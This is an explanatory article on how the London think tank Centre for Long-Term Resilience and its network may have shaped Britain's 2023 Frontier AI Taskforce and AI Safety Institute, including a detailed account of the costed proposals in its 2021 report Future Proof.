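# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Origins of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

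## What did Britain do about frontier AI in 2023, and why is a small think tank part of the story?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government unit that assessed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Ministers announced it in the spring of 2023, gave it an initial £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In March 2023, the government had published an AI policy that included no new laws and mentioned only in passing that AI might threaten human survival. The move from that policy to a national safety institute, referred to here as the 2023 turn, took about eight months.

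The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a small, donor-funded think tank in London that two former civil servants set up around 2020. In June 2021, it published *Future Proof*, a costed plan for protecting the United Kingdom against extreme risks, including those from AI. This was nearly two years before the government changed course on frontier AI in 2023, so CLTR can plausibly claim some credit for the change, though how much is hard to say because much else happened in between.

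*Future Proof* uses "extreme risk" to mean a high-impact threat of global reach. The term includes global catastrophic risks, such as a pandemic that kills many millions, and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's potential. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that the definition of frontier AI was contested. It gave the institute a slightly wider remit, which also allowed it to study a system with a single narrow task if that system had high potential for harm.

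### March to November 2023

The March policy was the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper published on the 29th. British governments usually set out their proposals in white papers. The policy rested on five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge an AI system's decisions about them. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, at first without a statute behind them, and there would be no new AI regulator. Ministers argued that legislating too early would put undue burdens on business. In a press release the same day, the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, they promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

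By then ministers had already announced the taskforce, earlier in March, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the country's security and foreign policy strategy. On 24 April, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan committed £100 million to what they then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, on top of about £900 million for computing power. A foundation model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on huge volumes of data so that it can do many different tasks.

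Someone who read only the April press release would probably take the taskforce for industrial policy. Safety was in the plan, but ministers also wanted businesses and public services to adopt AI, and they wanted the state to have "sovereign" capability of its own. They meant to spend the £100 million on infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots within six months. Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, though her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to use it.

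The emphasis shifted toward safety over the next eight weeks. In May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), got each of them to agree that his government could test new models before release. On 7 June, in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he announced an international summit on AI safety for that autumn. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was an investor who had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and co-written the annual *State of AI* report. The taskforce's funding stayed at £100 million, but ministers now named safety research in the run-up to the summit as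 a key focus for the coming months and did not mention the public service pilots.

Sunak publicly described the testing deal as "early or priority access", but TIME reported that nobody had yet settled what the phrase meant. Officials at first asked for the models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained system. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable asset, and officials dropped the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface.

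In August the government chose Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, as the summit's venue. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* also named Sunak's two representatives for the negotiations, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford. Clifford was an investor who chaired the state research agency ARIA and had advised on setting up the taskforce. On 7 September Hogarth published his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), which introduced the taskforce's new name. He justified the new name by the risks he expected from the most advanced models. He wrote that a model approaching human ability at writing software could worsen cyberattacks, and one that was good at biology could worsen biological threats.

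On 19 September, ministers told Parliament in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the unit's work still had three parts: safety research, strengthening British AI capability, and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. The government did not separate them until November, when the new Institute kept the safety research and the other two parts stayed in the department as ordinary policy work.

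The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Sunak had announced the Institute in the last week of October, and he launched it as the summit closed (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Hogarth stayed on as chair. The government promised the Institute the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

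The 2023 turn changed Britain's spending, expertise and diplomacy on AI, but left the March white paper's approach to regulation more or less intact. The Institute was not a regulator and took no responsibility for whether a company released a model. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that the UK had still introduced no new AI legislation. The government renamed the Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI now says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff since its founding, but it still had no regulatory power as of May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

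### Who makes policy in Britain

Formally, decisions rest with the cabinet, the group of senior ministers that the Prime Minister chairs. Cabinet decisions bind every member of the government, according to *Cabinet* by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how the British state works. Ministers discussed AI in cabinet in April 2023, the week before they announced the £100 million. But cabinet meetings mostly settle matters that departments have already prepared.

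Two people lead a government department. The secretary of state, a politician, chooses the policy and answers for it in Parliament. The permanent secretary, a civil servant, runs the organisation and, as its accounting officer, answers for its spending. Below them, officials draft white papers and run consultations. These officials are appointed on merit, serve whichever party is in power and may not do party-political work. The department responsible for AI was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023 and which employed about 1,500 civil servants.

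Officials stay in their departments when ministers move on. The Technology Secretary changed twice between April and August 2023, when Chloe Smith covered Donelan's maternity leave. Ministers therefore bring in their own people. The best known are special advisers, who leave when their minister does. The Institute for Government's *Special advisers* describes them as political appointees who give the party-political advice that civil servants cannot. Ministers can also recruit people for their subject knowledge. In April 2023 Donelan recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who put a PhD on hold to join DSIT. Hogarth later credited Rajkumar with a material influence on much of what the government did about frontier AI safety. Departments can also borrow staff from outside organisations on temporary placements called secondments, and can send their own staff out in the same way.

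The centre of government sits above the departments. No 10, the Prime Minister's office, sets the government's direction. The Institute for Government's *What is No.10 Downing Street?* estimates that it has around 300 civil servants and special advisers. That is small for what it tries to cover. Steve Brine, a former health minister, recalled in the Institute's *Working with Number 10* that he was surprised to find "a mini health department" there. Because its staff is small, No 10 has to work through the departments, which have the people to develop and carry out policy. The Cabinet Office, next door, supports the Prime Minister and cabinet and helps coordinate the rest of government. The Treasury controls spending.

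A think tank has no formal role in any of this. It can answer a consultation, brief an official or a special adviser, lend a member of staff, or publish work that a civil servant remembers when a minister suddenly wants options, but much of that leaves no public record.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

A new idea normally has to pass through several of these offices in turn, and officials in each have their own questions about cost. In April and June 2023, ministers said they would model the AI unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. They mainly meant that the unit would move quickly.

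The government had set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 inside the business department. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist from outside government, became its first chair the next month, and its staff came from the private sector, universities and the civil service. According to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023), a single panel of four ministers, from the health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, took all the key spending decisions. A contract could therefore be decided in one meeting instead of going from department to department. Research Professional News' *Government had to change rules and establish ministerial panel* reported that the panel dealt with investments above £150 million, and that by 8 December 2020 it had met six times and approved every vaccine contract. Officials could approve smaller sums. In the UK government's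 *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020 Achievements and Future Strategy*, the taskforce called it "inconceivable" that it could have secured its vaccines without this process and a ring-fenced budget.

The AI taskforce borrowed some of this. Its outside chair reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. It started with £100 million, about a fiftieth of the £5.2 billion that the Vaccine Taskforce agreed with the Treasury in its first summer. Ministers promised it the same "agility and delegated authority", but it is less clear how much authority they delegated. Hogarth's first progress report does not mention a special ministerial panel, and it placed the unit inside DSIT, with the permanent secretary as accounting officer and the same Treasury controls as any other departmental spending.

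So the Taskforce's speed probably owed more to the Prime Minister's backing than to special rules. Sunak released Ollie Ilott, who ran the domestic side of his private office, to become the Taskforce's director. The Taskforce also saved time by working with outside organisations. By the end of October it had 11 partners, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and the research institute RAND.

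Hogarth measured the hiring by researchers' combined years of experience. In June 2023 DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years in the field. Eleven weeks later the team had a combined 50 years, and by 30 October it had 150, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). This measure is flattering because a few senior recruits raise the total a lot when it starts at three. The team had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, which is still a fast start for a government team whose chair admitted that it could not match AI companies' pay.

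### Three versions of the claim

The boldest claim for CLTR and its allies is that without their groundwork there would have been no safety taskforce and no summit, at least not in 2023. Supporting that claim would take evidence that people or proposals from the earlier years were close to Sunak's decisions, and some reason to think he would have decided otherwise without them.

A more modest view is that the government would have acted anyway. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, the G7 leaders discussed AI at their Hiroshima summit in May, and the United States set up its own AI safety institute at about the same time as Britain. On this view, the groundwork made the British response faster or shaped its content. The change in the Taskforce's purpose between April and June is relevant to the question of content, because the government could have spent £100 million on chatbots for public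 services just as quickly as on testing models for danger, and somebody had to suggest the testing.

The groundwork may also have made little difference. Sunak met three chief executives in May, dozens of experts issued a public warning soon after, and he had the authority to act on what he heard. In that case, CLTR would have been right early, but the government would have done much the same without *Future Proof*.

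Few people at the centre of British government can start something new, so a handful of well-placed advisers might have swayed the decision, but a determined Prime Minister might equally have acted without them. Ministers announced the taskforce in March, two months before the Downing Street meeting, so that meeting cannot explain why the unit existed, though it may help to explain what the unit became. The explanation may also vary by decision. Early work that did nothing to bring about the summit could still have affected whom the Taskforce hired or what it chose to test.

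## Who founded CLTR, and how did it gain access to officials?

CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked at the Department for International Development, which ran Britain's overseas aid until 2020. Their expertise was in government rather than AI or pandemics. Mercer trained as a lawyer and helped manage a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. At the department, he advised on policy and wrote speeches in the Secretary of State's office and was also Head of External Affairs, according to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University. According to CSER, Dannreuther had worked across seven departments and had recently been a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office.

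While she was an official, Dannreuther also co-founded the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a network that helped civil servants do the most good with their careers. Volunteers ran it alongside their government jobs and wanted to pay for one official to work on it full time from inside a department, according to *EA Meta Fund Grants July 2019* (2019). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Another of the movement's funds granted $60,000 for the plan, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). The grant went to Samuel Hilton, who applied on behalf of HIPE's team and appears repeatedly in CLTR's early history. HIPE is now called Impactful Government Careers. Dannreuther probably left the civil service knowing sympathetic officials in several departments, which would have greatly helped a new think tank.

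### A company called Alpenglow

Accounts differ on whether CLTR was founded in 2019 or 2020. Its legal entity, Alpenglow Group Limited, was incorporated on 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, which reproduces the company register. Mercer became a director the same day. The company is limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits, and has no shareholders.

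The group arguably started work in earnest in 2020. Its first outside directors joined that February and March, and by the end of May it was helping other campaigners approach the government. CSER and CLTR both treat Dannreuther as a founder, although Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)* shows that she joined the board on 18 December 2020. The group was still using the name Alpenglow in mid-2020 and had become the Centre for Long-Term Resilience by June 2021. The company kept its original legal name, so one later donor lists it as Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited).

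The November date also puts the founding a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. CLTR says in its *About* that it began in response to an older problem, the way immediate political business keeps pulling policymakers away from long-term risks.

The outside directors brought some of the subject knowledge the founders lacked. Niel Bowerman, whom Companies House lists as an AI policy specialist, joined in February 2020. Jade Leung, a researcher with an Oxford address, and Cassidy Nelson, a research scholar, joined on 6 March. Leung and Nelson later co-wrote *Future Proof*. Leung left the board in December 2022 and Nelson in May 2023, so of the three, only Bowerman was still a director when Sunak announced the AI safety summit.

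### The groups that came first

Westminster had already encountered the idea of extreme risk before CLTR began its work there. Cambridge students had created an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017, with CSER's help. All-party groups are clubs of MPs and peers who share an interest. Parliament recognises them but gives them no powers or money. The students had been studying how other countries represent future generations in politics, and they ran the group's office. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2018) reported that 18 MPs and peers had joined by the launch in January 2018, including the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees.

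In March 2019 the students handed the group over to Hilton, who had received the HIPE grant, and Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight. Running it for the next 15 months cost about £38,000, according to the first impact report from the APPG for Future Generations. That money paid for roughly one full-time job. Membership rose from 23 to 75 in about a year, even though Brexit took up most of Parliament's attention in 2019.

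Before the December 2019 election, researchers from CSER and from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute signed a letter to party leaders and the people drafting manifestos. The APPG found no evidence that the letter changed any manifesto. The letter was partly an attempt to work out whether and how academics should approach No 10, but a last-minute veto disrupted the plan. The researchers had no settled way of getting their ideas about catastrophic risk to the right person in government.

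They did better in the House of Lords. In spring 2020, after lobbying by Rees and 16 other members of the group, the Lords agreed to set up a year-long committee on how the country assesses and manages risk. It was one of three special inquiry committees the Lords created that year, and it could require evidence from the government. Hilton and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, then gave evidence to it, so the small circle that had helped create the inquiry also supplied some of its ideas.

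The APPG's report for the period to May 2020 mentions Alpenglow in a single line. Hilton was campaigning to improve the government's handling of risk after the outbreak of COVID-19, and Alpenglow was "supporting with government engagement". In a sensible division of labour, the APPG worked mainly through MPs and peers while Alpenglow approached officials.

The campaign produced a paper by Baylon and Hilton on what Britain should learn from the pandemic. According to Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, Cabinet Office staff emailed in November 2020 to say they would review the method behind the national risk assessment. In February 2021, 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and parliamentary staff came to the paper's online launch. The following month, they report, the government publicly promised a review, and the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote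 to Hilton that his work had contributed.

That is better evidence of influence than most campaigners have. Brian and Hilton still thought there was about a one in three chance that the review would have happened anyway. Before they started, they would have said less than one in ten, but the change came so easily that it suggested officials might already have been planning it. They advised others to push on doors "that will open if pushed". Following that advice makes success more likely, but it also makes it harder to know whether the campaigning mattered. The same difficulty applies to CLTR, whose support Brian and Hilton acknowledged.

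A CSER researcher who commented on their report thought that the APPG, CLTR and the universities had together "played a significant role" in getting the government to engage with catastrophic risk. This praise comes from inside the network, though it is probably right to treat the groups as one network. Hilton, for example, had raised money for HIPE, run the APPG, held an affiliation with CSER and co-written *Future Proof*. This overlap makes it hard to separate CLTR's achievements from those of the other groups.

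### Why officials wanted help after COVID-19

The pandemic embarrassed the people responsible for national risk planning. Their main tool was the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's internal ranking of the risks facing the country. The government publishes a summary of it, the National Risk Register, which before 2020 had warned that a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths. Health officials had planned for a flu pandemic, and their strategy did not discuss lockdowns.

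In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the Lords committee how this had happened, drawing on interviews with a dozen current and former civil servants, most of which he and Baylon had conducted before the pandemic. One cause was the NSRA's five-point scale for harm. The top score covered anything that killed more than 1,000 people, so a disaster with 1,500 deaths could score the same as one with 150,000. If the scale had continued in the same pattern, COVID-19 would have been a seven or an eight. In 2019, officials had also shortened the NSRA's horizon for emerging risks from five years to two. This was a particular problem for AI, because few people in 2019 could have shown that it would cause a catastrophe by 2021.

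Hilton also found that the Cabinet Office helped departments understand the risks it had assigned them, but that there was "no pool of expertise" to help them write good plans. Some civil servants told him that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could point to a concrete and imminent danger. As a campaigner for reform, Hilton had reason to dwell on the failures, but he also told the committee that Britain managed risk reasonably well by international standards.

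Before 2020, academics had published warnings that diseases other than flu could kill millions. After the pandemic, officials found it harder to dismiss researchers who talked about unlikely catastrophes, and CLTR's subject sounded less like science fiction.

Officials also had other ways to reach such researchers. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026) describes how the pandemic strengthened the government's own channels for consulting academics, mainly the Government Office for Science and the network of departmental chief scientific advisers. CLTR's advantage was that its founders had worked as officials, so they could turn an academic's argument into something a department could use.

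Officials also had deadlines. By June 2021 the government had promised an AI strategy, a National Resilience Strategy and a review of biological security, and each needed a team of civil servants to write it. When *Future Proof* came out, Mercer named all three in a statement published by the Future of Humanity Institute and called the moment "a once-in-a-generation opportunity". Think tank chief executives often make such claims, but it was unusual for the government to be preparing three relevant strategies at once.

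### How CLTR worked with officials

In Whitehall, the official who drafts a document "holds the pen". A minister will eventually approve the text, but by then the drafter has decided most of its content, and later suggestions may come too late. An outsider therefore has to find out who holds the pen, which is rarely obvious from a department's website. For the NSRA, it was the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a team in the Cabinet Office. Someone who wanted a better pandemic plan would have had to go to the health department instead. Mercer's time in a Secretary of State's office and Dannreuther's in seven departments would have taught them how to find the right team.

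The next step was timing. Officials can use outside ideas most easily while they are consulting, and CLTR's published work follows the government's calendar closely. Between August 2022 and February 2023 it responded to six official papers, reviews and inquiries, going by the dates in CLTR's *Our Work* and its list of posts:

| Posted | What CLTR responded to |
|---|---|
| 8 August 2022 | The Future of Compute Review, on Britain's computing power |
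| 26 September 2022 | The Office for AI's policy paper on regulating AI |
| 28 November 2022 | A Commons committee inquiry into the governance of AI |
| 21 December 2022 | The government's new Resilience Framework |
| December 2022 | A Commons committee inquiry into updating the Integrated Review |
| 16 February 2023 | The public inquiry into COVID-19 |

In June 2021, ahead of that autumn's spending review, CLTR published *Future Proof* with costs for its proposals. At a spending review, the Treasury sets what departments may spend over the next few years, and officials need to know the cost of anything they want to include.

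CLTR then brought in academics, which was Dannreuther's responsibility, and with only two staff it had little choice. *Future Proof* had 11 authors, and only Mercer and Dannreuther worked for CLTR. In February 2022 Mercer published another joint paper, *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, with Ord and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. It addressed a strategy that officials were still writing. CSER researchers had already sent the Cabinet Office evidence for the same strategy in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021). Officials working on resilience were therefore hearing about extreme risk from Oxford, Cambridge and CLTR at about the same time. This may have looked like agreement among independent experts, although many of them were working together.

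The academics also learned to write in a form that officials could use. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord recommended that the government create eight "Risk Ownership Units" inside departments, each with two to six civil servants. The Treasury could quickly cost a plan for 16 to 48 staff, and could do much more with it than with a philosopher's estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Much of the remaining work happened out of public view. CLTR describes itself as giving the government "extra hands". It commented on drafts and red-teamed policies, testing them for weaknesses before they reached a minister. Donors covered CLTR's costs, so officials could get a second opinion without finding a budget or going through procurement. CLTR has published few specific examples of this work. In one, from spring 2024, it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-running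 risks, with contributions from both its AI and biosecurity specialists.

CLTR also ran workshops where officials could question outside experts, and it helped to place experts in government, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. A placement gives an expert more access than a briefing does, because the expert works alongside the officials who write policy, sees drafts early and is there when questions come up. In 2019, HIPE's organisers had raised money for a similar post inside a department. CLTR's best-known placement, a secondment to DSIT, came in 2023, after the government had started to change course.

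The published evidence about this access comes mostly from CLTR and its supporters. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* described the group in 2023 as an adviser to senior officials on AI, biosecurity and risk management, but Founders Pledge was recommending CLTR to donors at the time. Any figures for meetings, briefings or placements in CLTR's *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2022* would be self-reported too. They would also measure effort rather than influence, since an official can attend many briefings without changing anything. In a December 2025 retrospective on the APPG, Sam Hilton complained that policy groups, including those in effective altruism, often present the number of meetings they have held as if it were impact.

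### The first hires

CLTR had no staff besides its founders until the end of 2021. *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team*, which Longterm Wiki dates to 17 December, introduced Gabriella Overödder and Jess Whittlestone. Overödder, who had run Effective Altruism Sweden, started immediately as operations manager and strategy adviser. Her job was to manage CLTR's growth from two people to six by the summer of 2022. Whittlestone would join in March 2022 as Head of AI Policy. CLTR later hired Sophie Rose, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, to lead its biosecurity work, and by 2023 it had nine staff.

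Whittlestone's appointment mattered most for AI. She had a doctorate in behavioural science and was a senior research fellow at Cambridge, where she helped run a programme on the future of AI. She had contributed to *Future Proof* and to CSER's evidence on resilience, so she had already worked with CLTR. She had also advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Office for AI, and had contacts of her own in the part of government that wrote AI policy. Until then, much of the network's documented success had been with the Cabinet Office's risk planners, who were not responsible for AI.

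She joined eight months before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 she responded to the Office for AI's paper on regulation, the forerunner of the March 2023 white paper. Two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, CLTR posted the evidence she had co-written for the Commons inquiry on AI. The team drafting the white paper therefore had CLTR's advice about six months before publication, but still mentioned the threat to human survival only in passing.

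## What did the Future Proof report ask the government to do?

CLTR had set out what it wanted from the government well before Whittlestone joined its staff. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) listed 19 actions for the government to take within the next 12 months. Most of the ten that came with a cost were cheap by government standards, and the one large item was £35 million a year for computing power.

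### COVID-19 as an opening

Ord and colleagues published Future Proof on 2 June 2021, as Britain was emerging from the pandemic. They compared the moment to the years after the Second World War, when the country founded the NHS and helped to set up the United Nations. They argued that COVID-19 had set off a "social immune response", a public desire to prevent the next disaster, and urged the government to put lasting protections in place before it faded.

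Future Proof also presented preparation as insurance that would cost little compared with a disaster like the pandemic. It put the pandemic's cost to Britain in 2020 alone at over £300 billion, based on the rise in the official deficit forecast between March and November of that year. The report's costed proposals come to roughly £50 million a year, so the package would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of another £300 billion disaster by just one in 6,000. But Ord and colleagues did not estimate how far any proposal would reduce the chance of a disaster, so a sceptical Treasury official could have accepted the arithmetic and still doubted that a new risk office would have done much about COVID-19.

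They concentrated on biosecurity and AI because policymakers already knew more about climate change and nuclear weapons.

### Authors and endorsers

Besides the three lead authors, eight researchers contributed sections. The AI section was by Whittlestone, Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung, who by then advised OpenAI on governance and policy. Three biosecurity researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute wrote about pandemics. Hilton covered risk management, and Haydn Belfield of CSER covered research funding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is also thanked in the acknowledgements.

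The seven endorsements at the front of Future Proof came mostly from people with experience of security or government. These people included Des Browne, a former defence secretary; Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister; and Pauline Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's national security strategy committee. Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat politicians all gave endorsements, which would have reassured officials that the subject was safe to take up. The endorsements gave less support to the AI proposals, because none mentioned AI. Two of the endorsers, Browne and Martin Rees, also had ties to CSER.

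### Red, amber and green

Ord and colleagues rated each area green if it was already an extensive focus of government policy, amber if it received some attention, and red if the government almost entirely neglected it. The ratings were comparative and based on the team's judgement, without a scoring method.

Biosecurity got the worst rating, amber/red. AI and risk management were amber, and research funding was green/amber. AI rated better than biosecurity even though Ord's own estimates put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from AI with the wrong goals and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. The colours measured attention rather than danger, and by 2021 the government had an Office for AI, an AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), its advisory body on data and AI.

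The amber rating for AI was arguably generous. Officials often discussed bias, transparency and accountability, but Future Proof found that the government put very few resources into the full range of dangers that worried AI safety researchers. A rating for existential risk from AI alone would probably have been close to red.

### Five proposals on AI

The AI contributors worried about deliberate misuse, such as faked videos in politics, and about accidents in cars or power systems. They also expected slower changes to society, such as mass unemployment or a few companies and states gaining too much power. They thought wide use of the AI available in 2021 could already contribute to an extreme risk. They cited a survey of hundreds of scientists whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2040, and warned that such a system would be dangerous if its goals did not match human ones.

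*Future Proof* asked the government to spend £600,000 a year tracking AI progress itself, so that it would stop reacting late. Ministers could set up a new team within CDEI or the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, or expand CDEI's existing monitoring. The money would have covered about six senior experts, at £95,000 each including office costs, according to *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021), a working paper containing the calculations behind many of the report's figures. Grants for outside research would have been extra.

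Future Proof next proposed a British version of TechCongress, an American scheme that places technologists in Congress, at £1.5 million a year. It would put AI specialists into Parliament and the civil service. Departments such as the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office would also get technical staff to check the AI systems in areas such as policing, finance and power supply. Ord's working paper allowed for 16 specialists across government and a small team to run the scheme. It budgeted for ordinary civil service salaries, mostly between £50,000 and £60,000, which was probably the weakest part of the plan because AI companies paid more.

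Future Proof also asked ministers to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders detect an attack and order a launch. The Cold War had produced several near misses, and the report argued that automation would make an accidental launch more likely without enough benefit. The Ministry of Defence would first work out how Britain could credibly promise to keep AI out of these systems, then make the promise and press other countries to do the same. Britain would also renounce cyber operations against the nuclear command systems of any country that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposal had no price attached, but it would have restricted the intelligence agencies because the banned operations included spying.

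Stress-testing was the cheapest of the costed items, at £200,000 a year. Future Proof called for testers to attack computer and AI systems during development, training and early deployment, at regular intervals afterwards, and again before the systems were retired. Friendly hackers would look for flaws in the software and try to trick the staff who ran it. Organisations tend to play down faults in their own systems, so the testers would need an incentive to report them. The proposal was aimed mainly at defence, since the government had just announced a military AI agency and the Royal Air Force was adopting AI and drones. Ord's budget covered two officials, who could have set standards and organised exercises but could not have done much testing themselves.

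In the last of its five recommendations, Future Proof asked the government to bring the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon closer to those used by other countries. The ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without human oversight. No weapon in development could do that, so the British definition left almost nothing to discuss when other countries negotiated limits on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

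In its risk management chapter, Future Proof made a related proposal for a Defence Software Safety Authority, costing £5 million a year, to regulate the safety of military systems that relied on AI. Ord's working paper had put the cost of the same body at £538,000 a year for six staff, and Future Proof does not explain the difference.

### Computing power for safety research

The £35 million fund would give researchers free or subsidised computing for work on AI safety and for socially beneficial projects, such as medical diagnosis. Recent advances in machine learning had needed more computing power than universities and charities could afford, and Future Proof argued that this pushed research toward short-term commercial aims.

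*Future Proof* also proposed supplying outside researchers with computers to audit and certify commercial AI systems, and to build AI tools that could find faults in other AI. This was the closest the report came to proposing independent tests of AI companies' products. It did not propose an official testing team or any arrangement for getting access to companies' models.

Alongside the fund, the authors asked for more public money for technical safety research, without naming a sum. They wanted it to go to four subjects:

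- alignment, which means training a system to pursue the goals its designers intended
- robustness, so that a system keeps working in conditions unlike its training
- interpretability, which means being able to inspect how a system reaches its answers
- assurance, meaning strong evidence that a system is safe enough for a high-stakes use

The United States was considering a similar computing scheme at the time, which probably made the idea easier to promote in Whitehall. The £35 million figure is harder to check than the others because Ord's working paper did not estimate the fund's cost.

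### Three lines of defence

Future Proof based most of its plans for government itself on a risk-management model that banks and other large companies use. In this model, the people who run an operation manage its risks, a separate risk office checks their plans, and independent auditors check both. Ord and colleagues wanted the same arrangement for extreme risks because they thought nobody in government could make a department prepare properly.

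Future Proof proposed that Ord's Risk Ownership Units manage the risks from day to day inside departments. A Chief Risk Officer would lead a new Office of Risk Management, assign each risk to a minister and hold them to account for the response. Outside government, a National Extreme Risks Institute would audit and report on the work. It would answer to Parliament and ideally have an endowment, so that ministers could not quietly cut its budget.

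Suppose, for example, that officials had noticed in 2022 that language models were getting much better at finding flaws in software. Under Ord's staffing plan, a three-person AI unit in the business department, costing £260,000 a year, would have drawn up a response with the rest of the department. The Chief Risk Officer would have decided which minister was responsible. Otherwise, the business, defence and interior ministries might each have assumed that it was someone else's job. One AI official in the Chief Risk Officer's team would have coordinated with the unit while the office checked whether the unit's plan was adequate. The institute's only AI expert would then have looked for gaps in the plan, and could have raised them in the report the institute would publish with each Spending Review.

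This would have made it harder for a minister to ignore the problem, but it would have given officials no new power over the company that made the model. It also depended heavily on who became Chief Risk Officer. Ord wrote that the officer needed to be very senior, with vocal support from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. Without that support, departments could have treated the new office as just another source of paperwork.

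Future Proof anticipated the criticism that a separate structure would become isolated from the rest of government. It argued that the main problem was accountability rather than coordination, and included an oversight committee to bring the three parts together. It also offered a cheaper option, in which the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, would take over the auditing. This option would have kept the independent check but lost the specialist knowledge.

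The whole plan would have cost £8.3 million a year. About half would have paid for 48 staff, and the rest would have gone into a fund for the Chief Risk Officer's first reforms. In Ord's working paper, that fund already covers the AI tracking team, the technical experts and the stress-testing, so adding up the costs in *Future Proof* counts some of the money twice.

### Biosecurity and the other proposals

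The biosecurity chapter similarly aimed to stop the government preparing only for a repeat of COVID-19. Future Proof recommended making one body responsible for every kind of biological threat, including lab leaks and deliberate attacks, at £1 million a year. It proposed a £3 million prize for software that could identify unknown pathogens from the genetic material in a patient's sample. Another £1 million a year would pay for a leadership council and an official to connect biologists with the security services. The report also called for companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen every order for dangerous pathogens, and for the government to regulate them if any did not do so voluntarily.

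Future Proof also asked for a permanent team to rehearse disasters such as a long internet outage, at £800,000 a year, and for a study of the electricity grid. It asked the Treasury to change how it values future benefits. The Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5% a year makes preventing £1 billion of damage in 30 years' time worth only about £356 million today, which weakens the case for almost any long-term precaution.

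### How the government could track AI

*Future Proof* had only about a page on tracking AI. Two months later, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) explained the idea at length in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. The paper came from much the same circle, and Whittlestone and Clark thanked Mercer and Clifford, later an adviser on the Taskforce, for discussions and comments on drafts.

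Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement from monitoring. To measure something about AI, a government decides what it needs to know, looks for an existing test, and commissions one if none exists. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that officials can see changes. Whittlestone and Clark compared this to tracking inflation, which governments do continuously because a single reading would be of little use.

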